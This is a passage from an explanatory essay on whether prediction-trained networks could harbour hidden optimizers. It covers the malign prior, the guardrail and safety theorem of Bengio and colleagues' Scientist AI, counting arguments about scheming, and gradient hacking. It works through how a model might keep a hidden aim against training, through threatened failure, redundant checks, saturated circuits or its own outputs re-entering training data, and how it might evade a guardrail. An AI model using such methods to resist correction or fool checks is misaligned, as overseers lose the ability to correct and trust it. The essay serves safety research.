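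Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because a program that simulates a universe for billions of years to predict one word is useless to a learner with a time limit. In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, one participant suggests considering only programs below some length and running time. Another replies that this limit would exclude even a program that simulates our own universe, so the remaining programs would be efficient prediction methods, one of which might have goals. The defender points out that the total error is bounded, but as with any Bayesian imitator, the bound doesn't stop an agent from saving its errors for a moment that suits it.

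*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how agents inside a program could compute the prior they are trying to influence. According to one reply, the agents need only understand the prior well enough to exploit it, although a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the learner that contains it. Critics of Kosoy's version of the argument note that gradient descent takes few bits to describe but a lot of computation to run, so a cleverer algorithm looks easy to find if only description length counts, but hard to find if speed counts. Kosoy answers that an agent adds little running time to a task as large as emulating a brain, so only an extreme penalty on time would exclude it.

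A learner can also defer when its leading hypotheses disagree, as the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does. An honest model and a treacherous one make the same predictions until the treacherous one acts on its own aim. Suppose the honest model then gives the demonstrator's real choice a probability of 0.9 and the treacherous one gives it 0.01. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities and otherwise defers to the demonstrator, so here it almost always defers. Observing the demonstrator's choice then divides the treacherous model's weight, relative to the honest one's, by 90. But an ordinary language model has no list of hypotheses to compare and no demonstrator to defer to.

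For real networks, the most important reply is that gradient descent doesn't search over programs. It starts with one network and changes it in small steps, most of which have to lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability, and note that an optimization algorithm may not help until much of it is in place. A simulated universe full of scheming agents fails this condition badly, because a tenth of such a simulation predicts nothing.

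An optimizer built from a predictor's own parts is harder to rule out. Learning to plan on behalf of characters lowers the loss, and so does learning how developers train AI systems. Giving the planner a lasting aim lowers the loss further only if the network predicts better with that aim than without it. A network might also learn to act as a general inductor, which searches over hypotheses that could explain its data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that training would not use capacity on hypotheses about simulated worlds, since they don't lower the loss, but says that a sufficiently general search would include them anyway.

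### What researchers have reported

None of the interpretability studies described earlier, the latest of them from 2026, reports an optimizer with an independent aim in a network trained only to predict. The closest example is the small transformer that carries out a step of gradient descent on numbers in its context, and the objective of that step is to fit those numbers. These studies could easily have missed an aim that becomes active only on a rare cue.

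Researchers have also deliberately trained networks to behave well until a cue appears. This shows that a network can learn such a policy, but not that training on prediction alone would produce it.

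## Whether training is likely to produce a dangerous imperfect predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to put an upper limit on the probability that training a predictor produces a dangerous one. Their theorem applies at every stage of training, so it covers real networks, which never reach the optimum.

The theorem concerns Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI systems that act on their own. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, develops the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the theorem as part of a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues state what the design must satisfy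 but do not give a complete algorithm.

### Statements in place of text

An imitator learns what people would write next, while the Scientist AI predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. Software first records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as claims, with their source and date. For example, if the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the software would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor would then estimate the probability that the claim is true.

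The training target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, with more weight on models that have short descriptions, and conditions on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records:

Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

An imitator and the Scientist AI predictor learn different things from text that expresses human goals. If a person writes that they would do anything to stay in power, an imitator learns to produce such sentences in similar contexts, while the Scientist AI predictor treats the sentence as evidence about the person who wrote it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a perfect copy of a human scientist would not be good enough, because it would have the scientist's agency and perhaps the scientist's tendency to flatter.

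Few records state plain facts, so the predictor might never learn to answer factual questions about most subjects. The design therefore requires the predictor to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever someone claims X. A single fact about a drug can explain what hundreds of doctors, patients and journalists wrote about it. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to explain the data more compactly than a separate account of each speaker would, but they list this as an assumption to test by experiment.

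The new target changes the questions a predictor must answer more than the knowledge it needs to answer them. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good predictor of this kind could still recover ordinary next-word probabilities, for example by estimating the probability that a given person's next word was "tea". To do that well, it has to model people's plans and deceptions as thoroughly as an imitator does.

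### Futures that the prior treats alike

Training minimises an objective J that is zero only if the predictor gives the same answer as Pₙ to every query in a fixed family. Plain imitation gives no weight to contexts outside the support, so an honest predictor and a treacherous one can both have zero excess loss. The treacherous one would have a positive J, because J gives weight to every query in the family. Where there is no record to compare an answer with, the objective has to rely on consistency, for example by penalising probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one.

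Bengio and colleagues then show in what sense Pₙ has no stake in the future. Take a fair coin that somebody will toss next year, and swap heads and tails in every possible future while leaving the past alone. Each history is as probable after the swap as before. More generally, let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that keeps the past fixed and preserves all prior probabilities. By the definition of conditional probability,

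Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(x, y, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ)

Applying σ to x and y leaves the dataset unchanged, because the dataset is in the past. It also leaves both probabilities in the fraction unchanged, because σ preserves the prior. So Pₙ gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version, a property called consequence-invariance (Proposition 5.3).

A random walk shows what the property excludes. A marker moves one step left or right along the whole numbers, and before each move the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. People or machines react to the forecast in a way that makes any published value between 25 and 75 per cent the true probability. A predictor could publish 75 per cent when the marker is to the left of 5 and 25 per cent when it is to the right. All its forecasts would be correct, and the marker would drift to 5 and stay nearby.

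Swapping left and right around zero sends position z to −z, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a right step at z the same probability as a left step at −z. At 3, the steering predictor gives a right step a probability of 75 per cent, so at −3 it would have to give a left step 75 per cent. But the marker can only reach 5 from −3 by moving right. Therefore, no consequence-invariant predictor can steer the marker to 5 from every position on the line.

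The protection has gaps, most of which Bengio and colleagues point out. A predictor that steers the marker to zero passes the test, since zero is its own mirror image. So does one that pulls the marker towards 5 from the positive side, as long as it pulls equally towards −5 from the negative side. The example also assumes that all possible sets of forecasts are equally probable before release. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the predictor publishing the forecasts that lead to 5, those forecasts would be the honest posterior and would count as invariant. How much the property excludes in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

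The design deals with self-fulfilling forecasts separately. The predictor treats each released answer as an intervention, which can change the future but provides no evidence about the past. The imitator that chose between the prize and the frog did not make this distinction. If several forecasts would each come true once published, ordinary software chooses among them by a written rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

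Published criticism of Scientist AI is mostly about the 2025 proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the idea of a system that predicts the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult. The predictor in the 2026 design, however, does forecast the effects of its own released answers.

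### Training that takes no account of consequences

A half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors, so it almost certainly isn't consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be consequence-invariant instead. The objective, the updates and the choice of which saved copy to keep must not depend on what happens, or what anyone predicts or wants to happen, after a predictor's answers are released. Later observations of those answers' effects can enter the dataset only for a future training run.

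Ordinary imitation on a fixed record can also satisfy this, but the paper's formal requirement is stronger. If σ relabels the current predictor's answers, the next update must be relabelled in the same way, with the same probability. Gradient descent is unlikely to meet this requirement. It changes answers by changing shared weights, so correcting one answer also shifts the answers to similarly worded questions. A relabelling can also turn a short, common statement into a long, odd one, and a network will not learn the two at the same rate, so the updates would not be symmetric even if the objective were.

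Bengio and colleagues describe the formal requirement as strong and hard to test or certify from a predictor's behaviour. They leave its exact relationship to the informal rule for later work.

### What counts as a dangerous predictor

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail checks it using the predictor's own estimates. Designers specify a harmful event H in advance, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. The predictor estimates the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H, both for releasing the answer and for withholding it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the system withholds it.

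The definition of danger applies to the whole deployment. For a predictor Q,

a(Q) = log-odds of H with Q deployed behind the guardrail − log-odds of H if the system withholds everything

with any negative result counted as zero. The predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose. A limit of 1 lets the odds of harm grow by a factor of about 2.7, so a harm with a chance of 1 in 1,000 could rise to about 2.7 in 1,000.

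Both log-odds come from Pₙ, since nobody has access to the true probabilities. A hazard for which the data contains no evidence therefore does not make a predictor dangerous in this sense. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They admit that a description of H that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but say an imperfect description is enough for their purposes.

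Even the honest posterior could fail this test, because small risks add up. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the log-odds by 0.01. If 1,000 such increases simply added up, they would raise the log-odds by 10 and multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. The paper therefore has to assume separately that the guardrail keeps the whole deployment within the limit when the predictor is exactly Pₙ.

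### The theorem and its fallback

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their value of J. Within each band, they consider the share of dangerous predictors, weighting each predictor by how often random initialization would produce it. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the share within a band. Theorem 5.26 says that at every step of training

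probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. At any step, the current predictor lies in some band. Given the band, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C times the initial share of dangerous predictors in that band. That share is at most R, so the probability is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for the overall probability. If R is one in a million and C is 50, the probability is at most one in 20,000.

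With a finite number of bands, some finite C always exists, because training can't raise a share above 100 per cent. But if C is large enough, the product exceeds 1 and the theorem sets no limit. Whether the theorem is useful therefore depends on R and C, and no one can compute either directly.

The argument for a small C is that training has no signal for which of two equally accurate predictors would cause harm. It could favour the dangerous one only if danger happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether these quantities help to identify a stand-in for the dangerous set among predictors with the same loss.

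Readers who doubt this can rely on a simpler result in the paper's first appendix. With enough computation, the predictor approaches Pₙ, so its guarded deployment approaches that of Pₙ, which is safe by assumption. This result needs neither R nor C, but it guarantees nothing about any finite amount of training. The paper also assumes convergence only on average, meaning that the share of queries with a noticeably wrong answer tends to zero. At every finite stage, some rare queries can still have badly wrong answers, and a hidden optimizer waiting for a cue would need only such queries.

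### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users severely, the chatbot would need the guardrail to misjudge perhaps 100 critical turns with each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. Suppose that 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any particular error. If the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

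0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They call the 1 per cent illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence, but the tiny value of R does depend on it. If one predictor in a million has a single disposition that causes all 10,000 errors, R is at least 10⁻⁶, even if the other 999,999 make their errors independently. The disposition need not cause an error every time. If one predictor in a thousand misjudges each critical turn with probability 99.9 per cent, about one predictor in 22 million misjudges all 10,000.

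This can also be expressed in bits, with each bit halving the share. Ten thousand independent errors, each with a probability of 1 per cent, correspond to about 66,000 bits. Any mechanism that produces all of them and needs fewer bits will be more common than the same errors occurring independently. A 20-bit mechanism has a share of about one in a million.

A simple fault could make a predictor dangerous even if it has no aim of its own. The guardrail compares the predictor's estimates of harm with the answer released and with it withheld. If the predictor ignores whether the answer is released, the two estimates are always equal, so a guardrail with any positive threshold never blocks anything. If the chatbot is already manipulating its users, this fault lets through all 10,000 turns.

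The fault may well be common among untrained networks, because their answers hardly depend on such details. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a newly initialized predictor is cautious, because its first estimates of harm are near 50 per cent, far above any acceptable risk. That would help a guardrail that tested the level of risk, but their guardrail tests the difference. R could be close to 1 in this application, because it is the largest share in any band, including the bands where training begins.

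A refined version in the paper's second appendix limits the damage because it bounds each band separately and weights it by the chance that training is in that band. The design also guarantees safety questions a share of the training, which should remove such a crude fault. The example still shows how easily thousands of errors can share a cause.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write flawed code also changed its answers on unrelated subjects, which suggests that a network's errors can be correlated. GPT-4o had ordinary language-model training, so the result may not apply to Scientist AI, but a neural network trained as Scientist AI would also use shared weights for different subjects. Researchers could measure the correlation by training many predictors from different random initialisations. If two given errors each occurred in 1 per cent of predictors and were independent, both would occur in about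 one predictor in 10,000. A rate near one in 100 would mean that they nearly always share a cause.

The second appendix also offers a geometric argument for sparsity. It treats a predictor's deviation from Pₙ as a vector in a space with one dimension for each query. Harm requires an unusually large share of the vector's squared length to lie in the few dimensions that matter for H. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter, and all directions are equally likely. Those 100 dimensions then contain 1 per cent of the squared length on average, and the chance that they contain at least 10 per cent is less than 10^−313.

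The assumption that all directions are equally likely resembles an independence assumption stated geometrically. A network can't move its answers in all directions equally easily, because they all depend on the same weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that the sparsity can collapse if harmful deviations line up with flat directions, along which a predictor can change a lot with little change in loss. They say in their conclusion that nobody has yet shown that R is small for any specific scenario.

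### Whether accurate predictors are more often dangerous

The informal argument for a small R is that a randomly initialized predictor would hardly ever achieve a complex, harmful goal. This is convincing for a typical random network, which can't plan at all. But R also covers the low-loss bands, which contain the extremely rare random networks that predict as well as a trained one. Their abilities are quite different from those of a typical random network.

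An accurate predictor already has most of what a hidden optimizer needs, such as a model of how people plan and some knowledge of how developers train AI systems. It lacks only a lasting aim and a way to recognise an opportunity to act on it, and these might take few extra bits to specify. If so, hidden optimizers could make up a larger share of predictors as the loss falls.

Training is less likely to produce a dangerous predictor because such a predictor has to give wrong answers about harm, and wrong answers raise the loss. Suppose the objective is log loss, and the predictor reports a risk of 5 per cent as 0.1 per cent. This adds about 0.15 nats to the expected loss on each such query. But if these queries make up only a millionth of the training queries, any realistic total loss is easily large enough to include these errors.

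At zero loss, the only predictor is Pₙ, which is safe by assumption. At very high loss, predictors are too incompetent to scheme, though they may still be useless as guardrails. The share of schemers could therefore be highest somewhere in between, where real networks end up after training. Nobody has measured this share, and the theorem depends only on its maximum.

Bengio and colleagues propose a further safeguard against hidden optimizers, a second component called the Explainer. It generates statements that might help to answer a query, and the predictor combines their probabilities into its answer. If the network relies on the idea that some agent is pursuing a plan, that idea should appear among the statements, where people can inspect it. This partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's reports match what it internally represents.

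They concede that the safeguard does not solve the problem. A network may hold beliefs that never appear in its statements, and an optimizer in its weights could produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the distortions would have to form a coordinated pattern, and that such patterns are rare. This reply again depends on R, so the safeguard gives no separate reason to expect R to be small.

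The target raises a related worry, because a prior that favours short descriptions may give weight to the hypotheses Christiano described, in which distant beings produce the data and plan to insert a false answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior that gives substantial weight to a malicious agent will also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail will withhold the answer. This works if the hypothesis describes the agent's behaviour accurately. But Christiano's beings choose everything their hypothesis predicts, including the probability of harm. The theorem could not detect such a failure because it measures danger by Pₙ's own probabilities. The paper's safety case is conditional on a neutral prior.

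### Counting arguments in both directions

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors. This is a counting argument, which infers how likely training is to produce a kind of model from how much of the space of possible models that kind occupies. The best-known counting argument in AI safety reaches the opposite conclusion.

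Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out the counting argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, his term for a deceptively aligned model. A model that values good behavior for its own sake needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any would give it a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore "more" schemers among the models that do well in training, and other things being equal, training should select one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more compelling. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without some reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

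Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a huge number of functions fit the 992 problems and give arbitrary answers to the rest. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the chance of getting more than half of the remaining problems right would be about 10^−185,000,000. Yet networks trained on these problems do generalise to new ones.

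Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new examples. Many had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is a third if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, a half if one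 picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and a quarter if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defends Evan Hubinger and others associated with the counting argument by saying that they never meant to count functions. In the discussion of Bertrand's paradox, another commenter adds that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting unless the count includes very specific information. The essay's author replies that very few possible DNA sequences produce an animal with legs, but evolution could still make legs common. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likewise compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found.

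These replies also apply to a tiny R, since rarity alone doesn't stop a selection process. Bengio and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including C, which measures what the selection process adds. They also compare only predictors with the same loss, so the ordinary pressure towards accuracy doesn't count as enrichment.

But the addition example involves that kind of comparison as well. All the functions in it fit the 992 training problems perfectly, and the other problems give no training signal, yet training picks functions that generalise. Counted by functions, this is an immense enrichment without a direct signal, so C may be enormous even though R is tiny. Counted by how often random initialization produces each network, as the theorem requires, C may be far smaller, because random networks already favour regular functions over arbitrary ones. But then their errors will also tend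 to follow regular patterns, so R is larger and the estimate of 10^−20,000 no longer applies.

Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. This would help the case for safety, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. If this bias is strong, schemers are rarer among accurate networks than their short descriptions suggest. The bias does not protect against the guardrail that ignores whether an answer has been released, because that fault makes the predictor's output less sensitive to its input.

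## Whether a network trained by imitation can influence its own updates

A network that acquires a hidden aim partway through training could still lose it, because every later update changes the network. The case for deceptive alignment depended on the assumption that an optimizer could protect its aim by predicting accurately until the danger of modification had passed. Gradient hacking is a more ambitious strategy in which the network steers the updates themselves.

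Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) describes gradient hacking as a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer acting so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. The main example is a model whose developers have the resources to look for deceptive reasoning only once, at the end of training. A model with information about this limit could steer its updates so that the harmful behaviour became a fixed habit and no deceptive reasoning remained to be found. Hubinger proposes inspecting the model throughout training to prevent this.

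Richard Ngo gave a broader definition in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022). It requires a model to have knowledge about the possible courses of its training that the training algorithm doesn't use, and to use this knowledge to influence its training for a while, even if the effect later fades. Ngo has since renamed this broad idea "credit hacking" and kept "gradient hacking" for cases that exploit gradient descent itself. Credit hacking also includes exploration hacking, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning avoids an action that would earn reward, so that training never reinforces it. He doubts that the broad category is natural, since it covers ordinary deceptive alignment and even people who think about their goals knowing that doing so will change those goals.

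Exploration hacking doesn't work against imitation on a fixed record, because the recorded token appears whatever the network predicted. Suppose a network gives the right token a probability of 0.001. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to that token's log-odds has magnitude 0.999, so training strongly raises the token's probability every time the context comes up. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right token, the network samples that token only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the average gradient has magnitude of about 0.001.

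A network has two other ways to influence its updates. Its internal structure affects which weights an update changes, even when the data is fixed. Its outputs can also influence updates if they affect later training data.

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021), Leo Gao of the AI research group EleutherAI explains that when the data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of the weights. The network's weights determine its loss but can't change that function. A gradient hacker must therefore either settle at a local minimum (a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss) that happens to suit its aim, or exploit a flaw in the optimisation that keeps it from settling. If neither is possible, the loss function has to change, which requires new data.

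### What an update changes

The gradient for each weight combines the error in the network's output with the sensitivity of the output to that weight. The record determines the direction of the error, since giving the recorded token more probability always lowers the loss. The network's structure determines the sensitivities, and therefore which weights change most. A gradient hacker working with fixed data would have to exploit these sensitivities.

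Protecting an aim from training is difficult because gradient descent also acts on the strategy that protects it. If the strategy makes predictions worse, gradient descent changes the weights that implement it, the weights that supply its information and the weights through which it affects the output.

An aim that has no effect on the loss avoids this pressure, but the loss doesn't keep it in place either. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with this point in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, part of his report on scheming. Suppose a model predicts well because it hopes to escape later and make paper clips. A model that hoped to make staples instead would predict equally well, so training could turn one into the other without changing the loss. Carlsmith says the aim is free to "float around" among those that motivate scheming. If the model expected this, it would have less reason to scheme.

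Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If each update shrinks a weight by 0.003 per cent and nothing opposes it, the weight falls to half its size in about 23,000 updates and to 5 per cent in 100,000. A hidden aim could survive this if it depends on weights that also support a useful ability, such as modelling other people's plans. But the gradient changes those shared weights whenever that ability improves, and the aim may change with them.

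Carlsmith illustrates this with an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce whatever he did before stacking well. If his values and skills were separate, he could protect his values by stacking as well as possible, because the machine would need to adjust only his skills. Carlsmith doubts they are separate enough. The altruist might well come to love neat stacks and care less about his original purpose. In the same way, accurate prediction would protect a mesa-objective only if training could improve the network's predictions without disturbing that objective.

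### Threatening to fail

Hubinger proposed a more active defence, in which the model checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it doesn't. Gradient descent estimates the effect of changing each weight while the others stay the same, so any change to the objective would appear to cause failure. Hubinger accepts that training would probably remove the check if it often made the model fail, but he argues that the check prevents the change, so the failure never happens.

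*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (Ngo, 2021) objects that the effect of deliberately failing when a trait changes depends on how the failure begins. Suppose training favours an increase in the trait, and the model fails completely once the trait passes a sharp threshold. Just below the threshold, the gradient still favours an increase, because it measures only the slope at the current point. The next update crosses the threshold, the model fails, and later updates move the trait back and forth across it. If the failure instead grows gradually, the trait stops where the added loss from failing balances the reduction in loss from changing, and the model keeps failing slightly. In both cases the model actually fails during training, so gradient descent favours weakening the check that triggers the failure or the model's ability to notice changes in itself.

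*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that under supervised learning on independently drawn examples, ideal gradient descent would probably not let a gradient hacker form or last long. Ideal gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, each in proportion to its own effect on the loss, so a hacker connected to the output can't shield its own parts. It has no memory, so a hacker can't offer a lower loss later in exchange for a higher loss now. It also uses only the slope at the current point, so a sharp rise in loss nearby doesn't stop it from stepping there, and later updates repair the damage.

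Conjecture contrasts this with evolutionary algorithms, which accept any change that improves the whole. Under these algorithms, one part of a network can stay harmful as long as another part improves enough to compensate. Gradient descent would keep the improvement and remove the harm.

Real training departs from the ideal in several ways, and Conjecture lists four that a hacker might exploit:

- Developers usually clip gradients, which limits the size of each update. If each update can move the weights by at most 0.001, halving a weight of 1,000 takes at least 500,000 updates. However, weight decay at the rate above would halve it in 23,000, because it shrinks large weights by the same proportion as small ones.
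- Each update averages the gradients from a batch of texts, so a hacker might raise the loss on some texts and lower it on others in such a way that the effects on its own weights cancel. Conjecture considers this the hardest method to detect. It also looks very hard to carry out, because a language model normally processes each text in a batch without access to the others.
- In very flat or badly curved parts of the landscape, gradient descent makes slow progress, so a hacker could last a long time there.
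- Some networks contain operations that block gradients. Developers know where these are and can watch them.

Optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so real training isn't entirely without memory.

Conjecture's confidence rests partly on failed attempts to build a small gradient hacker by hand, though it acknowledges that a more inventive person might succeed. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion with the same aim, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These failures are better evidence that gradient hackers are hard to design than that training could never produce one, since gradient descent produces many structures that nobody knows how to build by hand.

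### A worked example

A made-up example shows what happens when a network fails gradually. Let a single number g represent the network's aim, and let g₀ be the value that the network protects. Training pushes g upwards with strength λ. A coupling of strength c makes the network's predictions worse as g moves away from g₀. The loss is

L = c(g − g₀)² − λg

When g equals g₀, the penalty has a slope of zero, so at first it offers no resistance at all. As g rises, the resistance grows, until the two forces balance at

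g = g₀ + λ/(2c)

With λ = 0.1 and c = 1, the aim stops only 0.05 from g₀. The defence has worked so far, and this is the balance Ngo described.

But gradient descent also acts on c. The slope of the loss with respect to c is (g − g₀)², which is positive whenever g differs from g₀, so each update makes the coupling weaker. If g settles quickly compared with c, we can substitute the balance point:

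dc/dt = −λ²/(4c²)

Starting from c₀, this gives c³ = c₀³ − ¾λ²t, so the coupling vanishes after

t = 4c₀³/(3λ²)

At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 updates. With λ = 0.1, the coupling lasts about 133 units if c₀ = 1 and about 133,000 if c₀ = 10. A coupling ten times as strong lasts a thousand times as long because it must fall ten times as far and starts out falling at a hundredth of the rate.

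For most of this time, change is slow. With c₀ = 1, the coupling takes seven-eighths of the time to fall to half its strength, while the aim's distance from g₀ grows only from 0.05 to 0.10. After that, the weaker coupling lets the aim move further, which weakens the coupling faster. The assumption that g settles quickly fails when c is below about 0.2, but more than 99 per cent of the time has passed by then.

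In this example, the coupling delays correction but doesn't prevent it. The delay could matter because developers of large models usually stop training before the loss has settled. If training lasts 10,000 units, any coupling that starts above about 4.2 is still present at the end. One that starts at 10 keeps more than 97 per cent of its strength, while one that starts at 1 disappears early on.

Gradient descent would not create such a coupling, because c only decreases. The network must have it from the start or acquire it through something that does lower the loss.

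### What the example leaves out

Hubinger replied to Ngo that he was most worried about deceptive models with nearly perfect loss. The loss then puts no pressure on the model's aim, so λ = 0 and the formula gives an infinite lifetime. Hubinger thought the remaining threats to the aim were random drift and the general biases of training, and that failing gradually would counter drift. Ngo answered that perfect loss isn't very relevant, because the real world is too complex for a model to handle perfectly. But for a text predictor, λ could be zero even if the loss is not, as long as the remaining errors are unrelated to the aim.

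Drift can also erode the coupling. Training on text remains noisy even at the optimum, because a batch in which people order tea and a batch in which they order coffee push the weights in different directions. If this noise moves g randomly around g₀, movement in either direction makes the predictions worse, so training still pushes c down on average. If the noise alone would spread g by s in one unit of time, the coupling lasts roughly 2c₀²/s² units. With s = 0.1, that is about 200 units for c₀ = 1 and 20,000 for c₀ = 10.

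The example's most important omission is that the coupling might be useful, which would help the hacker. Suppose the weights behind it also help with prediction, so that lowering c from its initial value of 1 adds ½k(1 − c)² to the loss. With λ = 0.1, any k above about 0.017 stops the erosion. If k is 0.02, c settles at about 0.81 and the aim stays about 0.06 away from g₀ however long training continues. Yet the usefulness lost by removing the whole coupling would add only 0.01 to the loss. A small amount of usefulness is therefore enough to create a local minimum of the kind Gao describes.

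A real network has many more weights, however, so training might be able to remove the coupling and keep the useful work. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance that all curved up would be about 10⁻³⁰. Directions in real networks aren't independent, and training tends to reach points with few directions in which the loss falls, so this calculation shows only why researchers expect poor local minima to be rare. Gao shares that expectation and suspects that nothing very strange happens in practice, but says he has no rigorous argument for it.

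Ngo also thinks a model probably can't create new local minima. He considers it more plausible that a model could affect the outcome of training at a point where small differences have large consequences, for example by predicting worse than it could to change its weights in a certain direction. Training would then change both the targeted weights and the weights that produced the decision to predict worse. If that decision came from general reasoning spread over much of the network, the weights that produced it might change relatively little.

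The coupling might also come from general reasoning. A network would not need a separate check if it could work out, on any text, that it should predict badly whenever its aim had changed. Carlsmith points out that the network would have to know its own aim, commit to a policy that depends on it, and respond to tiny changes, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes. He thinks this would be hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman. Imitation makes it harder still. Ngo suggests that an agent could keep up the strategy by leaving messages for later versions of itself, but an imitator's context during training is always recorded text, so it would have to work out the whole strategy afresh within a forward pass for every prediction.

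### Redundant and saturated circuits

In the discussion under *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, one commenter proposed duplicate checks as a way to hide from the gradient. If either check alone is enough to make the network fail, removing just one doesn't help, so neither appears responsible for the failure. Let a and b be the strengths of the two checks, from 0 to 1, and let the amount of failure be

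1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two checks with strengths a and b have a combined strength of a + b − ab, whose slope with respect to a is 1 − b. If both strengths are 0.99, the slope for each is 0.01, compared with 1 for a single check. But as each check weakens, the slope for the other grows. If the loss from failure stays constant, training takes about 4.6 times as long to remove two such checks as to remove one check of full strength. It takes about 14 times as long if both strengths are 0.999999, and the checks would last forever only if both strengths were exactly 1.

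Ngo replied that if both checks read the same internal quantity, gradient descent would change the weights that produce it. Another participant asked how the second check could arise, since it looks useless until gradient descent starts to change the first.

Saturation gives similar protection. Some artificial neurons respond strongly to input in one range and hardly at all in another. For the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope at z = 10 is about 0.00005. Another common type of neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so its slope in that range is exactly zero. If such a neuron receives negative inputs throughout training, no gradient reaches the weights that feed it. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) compares selfish genes, which can persist although they don't serve the organism, to circuits that survive because they resist updates.

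A circuit shielded from gradients cannot improve. Weight decay still shrinks its weights, and its inputs may come to represent something else as the rest of the network changes. Shielding could most easily preserve a simple behavior, such as a response to a single cue. A planner would need continual adjustment to keep working with the rest of the network.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* offers indirect evidence that updates are hard to resist. Developers have deliberately trained models to resist later fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning consistently undid this resistance within several hundred steps. The developers could choose the data and the training method, whereas a gradient hacker controls only what happens inside the network. If they can't find weights that resist change, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The essay acknowledges that better methods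 may exist. Its evidence also comes from resistance added late in training, and a structure that formed early, along with the network's other abilities, might be harder to remove.

### When outputs become training data

If a network's output enters later training data, a gradient hacker no longer has to work against gradient descent. It can produce text on which ordinary training makes the intended update. In the causal diagram, a fixed record removes the path from the prediction through the world to a later score, and retraining restores it.

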